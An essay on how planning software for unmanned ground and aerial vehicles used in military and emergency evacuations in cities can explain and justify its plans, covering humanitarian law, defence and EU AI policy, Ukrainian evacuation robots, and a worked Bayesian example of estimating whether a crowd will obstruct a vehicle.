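# Explainable and justified plans for unmanned military and emergency vehicles in cities

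## Unmanned vehicles in cities and the problem of a valid plan

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) travels over land with no driver aboard. An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, flies with no pilot aboard. Armies and emergency services use these vehicles to carry supplies along dangerous roads, look into streets before people enter them, and bring out the wounded. A person may still steer the vehicle from a distance using a camera feed and a radio link, software may steer it, or the two may share the work.

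Whoever steers the vehicle, someone has to decide beforehand where it goes and what it does if the road is blocked. A plan is a set of actions that a person or a program chooses in advance to reach a goal. It includes branches that depend on what the vehicle's sensors or operators observe on the way, such as "if the bridge is closed, return to the depot."

A planner is a program that computes plans from a planning model, which lists the facts about the world, the available actions, the conditions and effects of each action, and the goal. For a UGV bringing medicine from a depot to a clinic, the action "drive to the bridge" might require an open road and a charged battery, and its effects are that the vehicle is at the bridge and has less charge. The planner cannot observe some things that matter, such as whether a stranger at the bridge will let the vehicle pass. For these it has a belief,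 which here means only a set of probabilities, for instance 0.9 that the stranger stands aside and 0.1 that he does not.

Researchers in automated planning call a plan valid if the conditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A computer can check this exactly, but only against the planning model. If the model lists a bridge as open when a lorry is blocking it, a plan to deliver medicine across that bridge can pass the test even though the medicine will not arrive.

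### Explanation, justification, verification and validation

Four words that people often use loosely need to be kept apart here, and the medicine run is enough to do it.

An explanation answers a person's question about why the plan is as it is. For example, if a nurse asks why the vehicle takes the bridge instead of the shorter tunnel, the operator can tell her that the radio link fails in the tunnel. This does not establish that the trip was acceptable. For that, the operator needs a justification, which is an argument that the plan is acceptable under stated rules, given what the planner knew at the time. If the rules forbid any loss of contact near pedestrians, the operator can cite that rule and the signal strength that a colleague measured along the bridge route that morning. The justification for leaving at nine still holds if a radio mast burns down without warning at noon. A trip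 through the tunnel would have been unjustified even if it had gone well.

Verification means showing that a plan has a stated property in a stated model. A program might go through every branch of the medicine run and confirm that the battery never falls below a fifth of its charge. Validation means showing that the model and the stated property fit the real task. A technician drives the route on a freezing morning and finds that the battery drains twice as fast as the model has it. The verification contained no mistake, and the plan is no good all the same. (The terminology has a trap in it: the tools that planning researchers call "plan validators" check a plan against a model, so what they do is verification.)

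### What a city adds

Bartheye and Chaudron wrote in 2016 that planning for UGVs and UAVs is harder in urban areas because of city layouts, civilians who may be hostile or friendly, and enemies whose actions are hard to predict.

Layout is the most tractable of these difficulties. Buildings cut radio links and lines of sight, and a vehicle in a narrow street has few ways out, but a survey can put most of this into the planning model before departure. A survey cannot capture hostile intent, which is a person's intention to obstruct or harm. A planner can only estimate it from outward signs. Hostile intent is also separate from the person's legal status as civilian or combatant. A shopkeeper who drags a barrier across the road because he fears what the vehicle will attract intends to obstruct it, but he is still a civilian. An opponent who plans in turn makes planning harder, because he can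 study where the vehicles went last week and wait there. Past trips are then a poor guide to the next one, especially on roads that used to be quiet.

Bartheye and Chaudron divided the problem into four components: a tactical scheme, the implementation of that scheme as behaviour, a proof or explanation, and external factors. On a plain reading, the medicine run has all four. The scheme is to cross by the bridge and withdraw if it is blocked. The behaviour is the steering, braking and turning round. The external factors are whatever the planner does not control, such as the weather and the stranger. The division is useful because a failure can start in any of the components, as when the scheme is sensible but the vehicle cannot turn round on the bridge.

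The remaining component is difficult because a proof and an explanation serve different purposes. A ten-thousand-line proof can verify a plan without helping the operator understand it, and a plan can break the rules even when everyone finds its explanation clear.

### An older attempt: Full Spectrum Command

Military software that explains its own behaviour has existed for more than thirty years. In 1994 W. L. Johnson presented Debrief, a system for the simulated pilots in an air-combat simulator. It stored a pilot's state throughout the mission. Afterwards it could recall the moment of a decision and change items in the stored state to find which had been critical to the pilot's next action.

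Ten years later van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described a system for operations in a town. The system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player is a captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers. The setting copies the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning in Georgia and contains up to 80 civilians and opponents. The opponents wear no uniforms. The simulation therefore included all the difficulties that Bartheye and Chaudron later named.

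The captain writes his plan as an "execution matrix", a grid with a row for each platoon, a column for each phase of the mission and a task in each cell. Radio code words or set times move the company from one phase to the next. The software breaks each task into smaller ones for squads, then for teams of four and finally for single soldiers. Every task has conditions for starting, succeeding and giving up. This comes close to a planning model, except that the developers wrote the breakdown of each task by hand instead of having a planner work it out.

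Because so many layers separated an order from a soldier's movements, van Lent and colleagues saw a risk that trainees would feel that their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own failures. Doctors had raised a similar concern with the builders of medical expert systems such as Mycin in the 1970s, saying they would not take a program's diagnosis on faith. To explain its soldiers' behaviour, Full Spectrum Command logged thousands or tens of thousands of time-stamped records of tasks, units and events during a mission of half an hour to two hours. In the review afterwards, the captain could replay the mission, stop it, click on one of his soldiers and pick a question from a menu. The program looked up the state of that soldier's platoon at that moment and answered by filling in a ready-made English sentence.

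The menu's five questions covered the platoon's mission, the status of that mission, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. None of them began with "why", because the software lacked the information to answer such a question. For example, it had an instruction to secure the perimeter of a building before anyone went in, but nobody had stored the reason for it. By the definitions above, most of what the system produced was a status report.

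Van Lent and colleagues also mention that early versions answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers partly to keep the captain's attention on his platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatch arose because experts disagreed about how to read the doctrine and time was short. Removing the answers may be defensible in a training game, but in a vehicle with people aboard it would be wrong to remove explanations that exposed a departure from the rules rather than correct the behaviour.

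It is unknown whether the system helped anyone. The Army Research Institute surveyed soldiers who had used the game in 2003, and 60% said it had high training value while 18% saw little or none, but the results did not cover the explanation feature.

The solution that van Lent and colleagues proposed for the missing "why" has lasted. They suggested writing down the basic principles behind the tasks and letting an automated planner derive the behaviour from them. The program could then answer a "why" question by retracing its derivation, and the explanation would be sure to match the behaviour because both came from the same source. This guarantees only that the explanation matches the plan, so if the principles are wrong about the town, the explanation will contain the same error.

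### Evacuation robots in Ukraine

UGVs in Ukraine now carry real casualties, whereas Full Spectrum Command moved simulated soldiers. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, traces the practice to late 2023, when drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front. Ukrainian units began trying small wheeled and tracked machines to carry food, ammunition and the wounded, because these are much harder to spot than a truck and harder to jam than a flying drone.

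The number of UGV missions in Ukraine has grown quickly. *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the defence minister's count of more than 9,000 in March 2026. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.NEWS) gives 31,398 supply and evacuation missions for October. Sources disagree about whose missions the August figure of about 25,000 covers. UA.NEWS credits it to the National Guard alone, while *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media) attributes it to Ukraine's ground robots in general, which fits the minister's count better. Most of these missions evidently carry freight. According to UA.NEWS, ground robots account for at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations.

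Units use the same UGVs to evacuate soldiers and civilians. Defense News reports that on 25 April a UGV caught up with a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested ground near Lyman. It carried a blanket with the words "Grandma, get on!", and a reconnaissance drone flew overhead. Censor.NET's *Soldiers used ground robot to evacuate resident of Mykolaivka from under shelling* describes a mission that a UGV battalion planned after a woman in a front-line village asked its brigade for help. The operators of ground robots, reconnaissance drones and interceptor drones watched the whole route together in real time. UNN's *In Donetsk region, border guards evacuated a wounded soldier* describes an evacuation inside the city of Kostiantynivka, where a border guard used a UGV to fetch a drone pilot with leg wounds from a position no ordinary vehicle could reach.

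Many of these missions did not go as intended, which is where the branches of a plan matter. UA.NEWS's *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes how the robot carrying the casualty sank into mud in an open field. A second robot pulled it free, and the journey took more than six hours. Censor.NET's *Assault troops from 33rd Separate Assault Brigade* describes the evacuation of two elderly civilians in an armoured trailer. The robot transporting them stopped after an attack by FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Operators flew food and water to the pair through the night, and a second robot fetched them at dawn. Censor.NET's *Russians attacked evacuation robot carrying civilians with FPV drones, despite red crosses* seems to describe the same evacuation, and in it an officer of the unit says that both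 robot and trailer bore clear medical markings. Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, reports on a rescue that took four machines. People sometimes travel beside an unmanned vehicle. Mukhina (2026), in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*, describes soldiers who walked the entire route with the robot to protect the wounded civilians on it.

Nearly all of these accounts come from the units that carried out the rescues, which have far more reason to publish their successes than to film their failures. The accounts are good evidence of what can happen on such a trip, but they can't be used to estimate how often one goes wrong.

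People do most of the driving. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *'Robots don't bleed'*, define the land drones as remotely controlled vehicles. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes a soldier who directs supply and evacuation missions from a basement less than 10 kilometres from the front. The robot in the mud had both an operator and a navigator.

Software has started to take over part of the steering. In late October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard announced a supply run near Kharkiv under AI control. UNIAN and UA.NEWS both reported that the vehicle covered nearly 20 kilometres with no human intervention. 24 Канал's more detailed *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) reports instead that the machine drove 93% of the route by itself and the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. Another robot had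 first scanned the route with lidar, a laser sensor, to make a three-dimensional model of the ground. The supply robot followed that model while its cameras detected the road, its edges and obstacles, and the operator could still correct the route or set the speed. The autonomy was limited to driving, since people chose the route and decided whether to go. The vehicle carried freight, and the regiment plans evacuation of the wounded as the next stage.

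*AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported on 2 December that the manufacturer Tencore was claiming a world first for a much longer operation. Three weeks earlier, the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first, and it had not named the unit involved. These claims come from interested parties, so the question of who was first is best left open.

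The situation is similar for aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine's military debuts aerial rescue drones hoping to cut evacuation times* (2026) covers the first two battlefield evacuations by a six-rotor drone with a closed capsule. One of the soldiers had waited two days for a flight of less than 15 minutes. The manufacturer advertises autonomous navigation and also intends to supply pilots.

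In 2026 an evacuation robot usually has a human planner, who can explain why it took a certain road. As software takes over more of the route planning and other decisions, the explanation will have to come from another source. Passengers already have questions, and a platoon commander cited by UNIAN admits that the wounded do not always agree to ride on a robot and that three or four vehicles can be lost in a week. Other people may also be entitled to an explanation, some of them by law.

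### An evacuation with two roads

The Ukrainian missions mostly cross open country, and the main danger comes from the air. Bartheye and Chaudron described a city problem that involves strangers whose intentions nobody knows. This problem is easier to examine in a smaller case, for which all the numbers are invented.

An unarmed UGV in a city has two wounded people aboard and must take them to a medical post. The shorter route is along Market Street, where a group of people has gathered at a junction. They may be waiting for a water truck or planning to stop the vehicle. If they block the UGV, it turns back and reaches the post much later. The other route, River Road, is longer, but the planner assumes it is clear. Before the UGV leaves, a drone can fly over the group and look for a warning sign, such as people carrying barriers into the road. The UGV waits during this check, and the wait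 counts towards its arrival time.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Market Street, group lets the vehicle pass | 6 minutes |
| Market Street, group obstructs and the vehicle turns back | 25 minutes in all |
| River Road | 11 minutes |
| Chance that the group obstructs | 5% |
| Time for the drone to look first | 2 minutes |
| Chance of a warning sign if the group is obstructive | 90% |
| Chance of a warning sign if the group is peaceful | 20% |
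| Arrival counts as late after | 15 minutes |
| Highest permitted risk of lateness | 2% |

The roads, travel times and possible actions are part of the planning model. The 5% is the planner's belief about the group before the drone has looked. The last line is a chance constraint, an upper limit on the probability of a stated bad outcome. Whoever is responsible for the mission sets it, because no calculation can determine how much risk of lateness two wounded people should have to bear. The warning sign is informative but not conclusive, because some obstructive groups don't show it and some peaceful groups do. The planner has a probability for the group at the junction but none for River Road, which is clear in this model only because someone entered it that way.

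## Who must be given reasons, and under which rules

Before the UGV in the evacuation example can leave, a commander has to accept the plan, an operator has to know what the vehicle will do, and a medic has to prepare two patients for the ride. If the vehicle knocks someone down on River Road, the injured person, an investigator and perhaps a court will want reasons too.

| Who asks | When | Typical question | What the answer has to contain |
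|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Before departure | Is this risk within the limits I set? | The risk of each option and the assumptions behind it |
| Operator | Before and during the trip | What will it do next, and when should I step in? | The next branch and what triggers it |
| Medic | Before and during the trip | Why not the shorter road? | Likely and worst arrival times on both roads |
| Affected civilian | Mostly afterwards | Why did it come down my street, and why did a drone film me? | A plain account, and the name of someone who answers for it |
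| Investigator | Days or weeks afterwards | What did the planner know, and did the vehicle follow the plan? | Time-stamped records |
| Court | Months or years afterwards | Was the decision lawful, given what people knew? | The rule, the evidence and the person who decided |

An operator may have only a few seconds to read an explanation of the vehicle's plan. A court can spend months on one, and will want evidence that would only distract the operator. Telling residents the route in advance would also reveal it to anyone who might ambush the vehicle. Their explanation can therefore wait until after the trip, but they should still receive one.

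### Questions for planning a rescue

Finding out who needs which answer is easiest while engineers are still designing the system. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) wrote 17 "probing questions" for this purpose in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*. They were building a system in which several UAVs search for people in danger while a human supervises and can step in. The questions came from missions they had worked through with firefighters in South Bend, the US Navy and others.

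Four of the questions concern explanations: in which concrete situations people would want a UAV to explain itself, why they would want this, what information the explanation must contain, and when a person might overrule the UAV after hearing it. The last question is probably the most useful, because it ties the explanation to something a person can do.

In one of the group's river-rescue scenarios, a UAV spots someone in the water and must choose between calling a second UAV with a flotation device and filming until the rescue boat arrives. It chooses by comparing the two arrival times. The boat's crew may know that they are running late, and the incident commander may see on the video that the victim is unconscious and could not use the device. The crew and commander can correct the decision only if they know what it was based on. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want every explanation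 to state the information the UAV had at the time, its decision, and a reason a person can follow.

In the evacuation example, the medic will ask for an explanation if the UGV takes River Road, since Market Street is shorter. The answer has to include both travel times, the 5% chance of obstruction, and the 2% limit on lateness, which driving straight down Market Street would break. If the medic replies that one patient cannot wait 11 minutes, the commander, who set the limit, has to decide whether to change it. A resident might say that a water truck is due at the junction, which would be a reason to revise the 5% estimate.

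Another of the 17 questions is what constraints safety, ethics, regulation or people's trust place on the software's freedom to act. Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of a US aviation rule against flying drones at night without a waiver. The rule changed in April 2021, and pilots no longer need a waiver if they have had the required training and the drone carries anti-collision lights.

The group had not yet used its questions in live interviews. It tried them on a firefighting scenario by answering them from notes from brainstorming sessions in 2019. Its list of stakeholders also leaves out the people the UAVs rescue and the bystanders they film, so a service that uses the questions should also put them to residents and former patients.

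### What humanitarian law asks of an unarmed vehicle

Many of the constraints on an army at war come from international humanitarian law. The main treaty on the conduct of hostilities is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not a party but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence (Article 49). Most of the rules raised in debates about military AI depend on whether an act is an attack. A UGV carrying two patients is not carrying out an attack, so only part of the law applies to it directly.

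| Rule in Protocol I | Where it applies | Effect on the unarmed UGV |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction between civilians and combatants (Article 48), with the presumption of civilian status (Article 50) | Chiefly decisions about whom to attack | Indirect: others may use the vehicle's data |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Attacks | None |
| Verifying the target, warning civilians, calling off the attack (Article 57, paragraph 2) | Attacks | None |
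| Constant care to spare civilians (Article 57, paragraph 1) | Military operations in general | Route, speed and waiting places |
| Keeping military objectives away from crowds, as far as feasible (Article 58) | Areas that a party controls | Where a military supply vehicle may stop |
| Legal review (Article 36) | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | None in the ordinary case, until someone arms the vehicle or links it to a weapon |
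| Care for the wounded with the least possible delay (Article 10) | Wherever there are wounded | Direct: lateness matters in law |
| Protection of medical vehicles (Article 21) | Vehicles that do only medical work | Direct, if the vehicle qualifies |

Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. When the UK joined the Protocol, it declared that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the Geneva Conventions charge with humanitarian work in war, interprets this as requiring an act designed to help one side against the other. The shopkeeper who drags a barrier into the road out of fear is not taking a direct part under that interpretation.

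The presumption of civilian status is a rule about how to treat people, and a planner should not turn it into a number. Everyone at the junction could still be a civilian even if the chance of obstruction were 100% rather than 5%. The planner may therefore assign whatever probability of obstruction the evidence supports, while its users still treat everyone in the group as a civilian.

How a drone's software describes people matters most when the data leaves the mission. If the software labels a man at the junction "hostile" on a map shared with other units, one of them may treat the label as grounds for an attack. An unarmed drone can thus lead to a misidentified civilian being harmed. A record that he "carried a barrier into the road at 10:42" is just as useful to the planner and less likely to mislead anyone else.

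The treaty's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Evacuation planners also weigh risks to bystanders against benefits to patients, but this is not proportionality in the treaty's sense, because the treaty allows some civilian deaths for the sake of a military advantage and ambulance drivers have no such allowance.

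The duty of constant care is the part of Article 57 that may apply to the UGV. The uncertainty arises because the duty covers "military operations", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary describes as movements and activities with a view to combat. A supply run to a fighting unit fits that description better than a medical evacuation does. It is prudent to assume that the duty applies, since a careful driver would take the same precautions anyway, such as slowing down near pedestrians.

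A planner can inadvertently break the conditions for medical status. The Protocol protects a vehicle as a medical transport only while it does exclusively medical work. A UGV may change roles, but one that carries ammunition to the front and returns with patients is not a medical transport on the way out, and displaying a red cross then would be misleading. Medical aircraft may not collect intelligence (Article 28), so claiming medical status for a reconnaissance drone that watches a crowd would be unwise.

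The UK also declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This is close to the definition of a justification used here. In practice, someone has to keep a record of that information, because a court that sees only the outcome cannot tell a reasonable decision that went badly from a reckless one.

### Military policy in 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known US policy on military autonomy, covers autonomy in weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms such as the evacuation vehicle. For weapons, it requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

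The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The press does not seem to have reported a new version, but the department could have issued one without publishing it.

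A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing, verification and validation or reduced human judgement over force. The directive's scope is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

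The US changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg had seen the unpublished document, which describes a human initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

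None of this governs an evacuation, but the same shift could easily happen there. A person who chooses a route can give his own reasons for it. Someone who only monitors a route that software chose has to get the reasons from the software. Otherwise, he can say only that he saw no reason to object.

Broader policies on military AI cover unarmed systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) summarises older principles from the US Department of Defense and NATO. The American list includes traceability, meaning that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the system and that its data sources and design can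 be audited. NATO's list also includes explainability.

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence. It puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. "Understanding" requires that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role, and that designers build in the means for this. Those people arguably include a medic who has to choose between a robot and a six-hour wait.

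### The Geneva dispute over "predictable" and "explainable"

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An expert group met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to agree on elements for a future instrument. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the positions it records are clear enough.

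One disagreement was over a paragraph that would require weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Mexico welcomed the wording as a basis for human control and accountability. Australia pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings. It argued that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects within the law, so it wanted the text to include the word "adequately". Singapore supported such a qualifier. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, saying that any responsible commander would want both.

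The UK said that none of these words has a distinct legal meaning. It wanted systems to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using them. It also suggested dropping "traceable", arguing that it refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic and so overlaps with "explainable".

The revised draft, by contrast, seems to give explainability less weight. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session, Chile complained that explainability was no longer treated as equal to the other three terms, though it was willing to join a consensus. Peru listed reliability, predictability and traceability among the parts of the revised text that it valued, but not explainability.

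The change may not matter much to an investigator, because a traceable system leaves the records he needs. It matters more to a commander before a mission, because she can learn from tests that a system behaves predictably, but not why it ranks one plan above another for that mission.

The draft could not bind anyone by itself. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Unarmed UGVs fall outside these talks, but an army that buys planning software for all its vehicles may well use the same vocabulary in every contract.

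### Emergency services and the EU AI Act

A fire brigade in peacetime is subject to ordinary law on traffic, aviation, privacy and negligence. In the European Union it may also have duties under the AI Act of 2024. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, a military system comes under the Act if it is used, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes. If an army lends an unmanned ground vehicle to a city's ambulance service, the vehicle's planning software could therefore come under the Act.

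The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for dispatching emergency services or deciding who gets help first. A planner that decides which patients get the next UGV plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a planner qualifies if it chooses between two streets for a vehicle already on its way. AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle or machine can also count as high-risk, through separate product rules.

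Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions that let users interpret the output. The service that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision was based on a listed system, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and, they believe, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose injury worsened because a dispatch system sent help to someone else first could use this right. Protocol I gives civilians in a war zone no comparable right to an explanation.

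*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postpones the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How much explanation does the military need?

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations matter less to soldiers than the policy documents suggest. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. The user of a missile defence system that reacts to an object's speed and heading, for example, needs to be able to predict what it will do, and can learn that in training. If the AI is simple, its workings are visible anyway. Even for opaque systems such as neural networks, Wood thinks explanations mostly help the engineers who build and repair them.

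Wood's reasoning depends on whether anyone supervises the machine during a mission. If nobody does, nobody is there to read its explanations, and reading them beforehand helps little because the list of everything the machine might encounter would be too long to use. If someone does, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes more time than combat allows. Explanations can also be uninformative. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmap, a picture of the areas it had relied on, was nearly the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

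Wood would rather have people work with a system until they know how it behaves, as a handler does with a dog. He can tell six kinds of sniffing apart in his own dog, and he doubts that a stranger could learn to do so from a written description. He fears that explanations will tempt armies to skip this training and treat "explainable" as a box to tick. He cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, rather than a lack of explainability.

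Much of this is convincing as advice about operators, but it works less well for the other people who ask for reasons. A handler who knows the UGV may correctly predict that it will take River Road without knowing whether the trip keeps to the 2% limit. The commander needs to know that before she approves the plan, and an investigator or a court may need to know it later. None of them has trained with the vehicle. Wood accepts that explanations have value before and after a mission, but he has engineers in mind rather than commanders, investigators or courts.

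His objection to explanations in advance is also weaker for a plan than for a neural network. The evacuation plan has a handful of branches, and a commander can read them all. Because the planner works from a written model, a program can retrace the steps that led to River Road. With a network, it often has to guess what the network responded to. (If a network interprets the drone's video of the junction, Wood's doubts apply to that part in full.)

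Even for networks, some evidence does not support Wood. Anneken and colleagues describe a surveillance system that cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. The heatmap shows that the software has misinterpreted a harpoon on what is in fact a fishing boat. Employees of a sensor manufacturer and a research institute devised this scenario, so it establishes only that an explanation could help a user at the moment of decision.

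The comparison with dogs is harder to apply in the field, where the Ukrainian platoon commander who can lose three or four vehicles in a week has little chance to get to know any one of them. His operators can still get to know the software that the vehicles share, at least until an update changes it. Wood's position therefore supports an easily tested requirement that an operator be able to predict, before he supervises a mission, what the vehicle will do in situations he has not seen. An explanation that does not improve his predictions may still be useful to the court, but it should not appear on his screen.

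### What the evacuation plan must be able to show

Some of the following points come from law and some only from good practice. Before the UGV leaves, the people responsible for the plan should be able to show:

- **Who decided.** The plan names the person who set the 2% limit on lateness and the person who approved the trip.
- **Where the inputs came from.** The 5% chance of obstruction, the travel times and the assumption that River Road is clear each have a source and a time.
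- **That the risk is within the limit.** The commander can see the risk of lateness for the chosen option and for those that the planner rejected.
- **What happens at each branch.** The operator knows what the vehicle will do if the group blocks the road, if the drone sees a warning sign or if the radio link fails, and who may overrule it.
- **Why the patients are going this way.** The medic can compare the likely and worst arrival times on both roads and knows whom to tell if a patient gets worse.
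- **How the plan spares bystanders.** The route, the speed near pedestrians and the place where the vehicle waits for the drone all take account of people nearby.
- **That intent and status stay separate.** The records describe what people at the junction did and do not label anyone a combatant because he might obstruct the vehicle.
- **That any medical marking is truthful.** A vehicle that displays a red cross does only medical work for as long as it displays it.
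- **That the operator can predict the vehicle.** He has passed a test on situations that were new to him.
- **That others can check it later.** An investigator can reconstruct what the planner knew at each decision, and a resident of either street can get a plain answer from a named office.
- **Which civil rules apply.** If an emergency service in the EU runs the mission, someone has worked out whether the planner counts as high-risk.

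## Modelling people whose intentions are unknown

The 5% chance of obstruction in the evacuation example concerns people whom nobody on the mission has met, and it is probably the weakest input in the plan. It has to come from an estimate of how often people in their situation stop a vehicle, which the planner can then revise based on what these people visibly do.

### Status, intention and behaviour

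A camera records a person's behaviour but not his legal status or intention, and none of the three reliably indicates the others. An off-duty soldier in a T-shirt who queues for water is a combatant, but he has no wish to obstruct anyone and behaves like the rest of the queue. The shopkeeper with his barrier is a civilian who does intend to obstruct. A council worker who drags the same barrier to the same spot to keep a space free for the water truck looks just like the shopkeeper on video.

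A single label of "hostile" or "friendly" cannot record both a person's status and their intention. An enemy soldier may intend no harm, while a civilian shopkeeper may intend to cause it. If the planner stores only the label, anyone who reads it later has to guess whether it describes status or intention.

The military meaning of "hostile intent" makes the guess riskier. *Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016), which draws on about 50 interviews with soldiers, veterans and other experts, gives the US definition as "the threat of imminent use of force". Troops who encounter such a threat may fire in self-defence. Blocking a road does not meet that definition, but it does count as hostile intent in the broader sense used here. A soldier who reads "hostile intent: 19%" on a shared map could therefore take it as a reason to shoot, as could a soldier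 who reads the label "hostile".

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes an invented scenario in which software monitors the ground around a military camp. Its display mostly reports what people are doing rather than what they intend. The software reports with high confidence that some moving objects are people. It gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a lower but still substantial score to "digging". An officer turns a camera on the group and finds children playing. Because the software reports its uncertainty about the behaviour, the officer knows what to check.

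### What a warning sign is worth

Bayes' rule is used to calculate how much new evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is called the prior, and the belief afterwards is called the posterior. If there were 1,000 junctions like the one the drone looks at on Market Street, a prior of 5% would mean that groups at 50 of them will obstruct the vehicle. The drone sees a warning sign at 90% of those 50 junctions and at 20% of the 950 peaceful ones.

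| | Warning sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group obstructs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Group is peaceful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The drone raises an alarm at 235 junctions, and at 190 of these the group would have let the vehicle pass. About four alarms in five are false. As a formula:

P(obstructs | sign) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%

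If the drone sees no sign, the chance of obstruction is 5 in 765, or 0.65%. The detector catches nine out of ten obstructive groups, but most of its alarms are false because peaceful groups are much more common and it mistakes a modest share of them for obstructive ones.

The answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | After a warning sign | After no sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
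| 5% | 19% | 0.65% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 53% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

The same video could thus support a belief of 4% or 82%. If the prior is above about 14%, even a group that shows no sign has more than a 2% chance of obstructing the vehicle.

A belief of 19% is enough to justify a detour, because driving along Market Street after an alarm would carry a 19% risk of late arrival, far above the 2% limit. If the group was peaceful, the patients wait a few minutes longer. Someone who cleared the junction by force whenever the drone saw a sign would, over the same 1,000 junctions, use force on 190 groups that were going to stand aside and 45 that were not. Even a perfect detector would not justify this, since obstruction does not settle anyone's legal status. How much evidence is enough depends on the action it is used to justify, so no fixed percentage can mark the point at which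 a group becomes "hostile".

### Where a prior could come from in a city

A prior is easiest to defend when it comes from a record of many similar trips. If vehicles have passed 60 groups on comparable streets and nobody has obstructed them, a true rate above 5% is unlikely, because at that rate 60 passes without obstruction would happen less than one time in 20. Supporting a prior of 1% in the same way takes about 300 uneventful encounters. Both figures assume that encounters are independent and that future trips will resemble past ones, which an opponent who studies the routes can make false.

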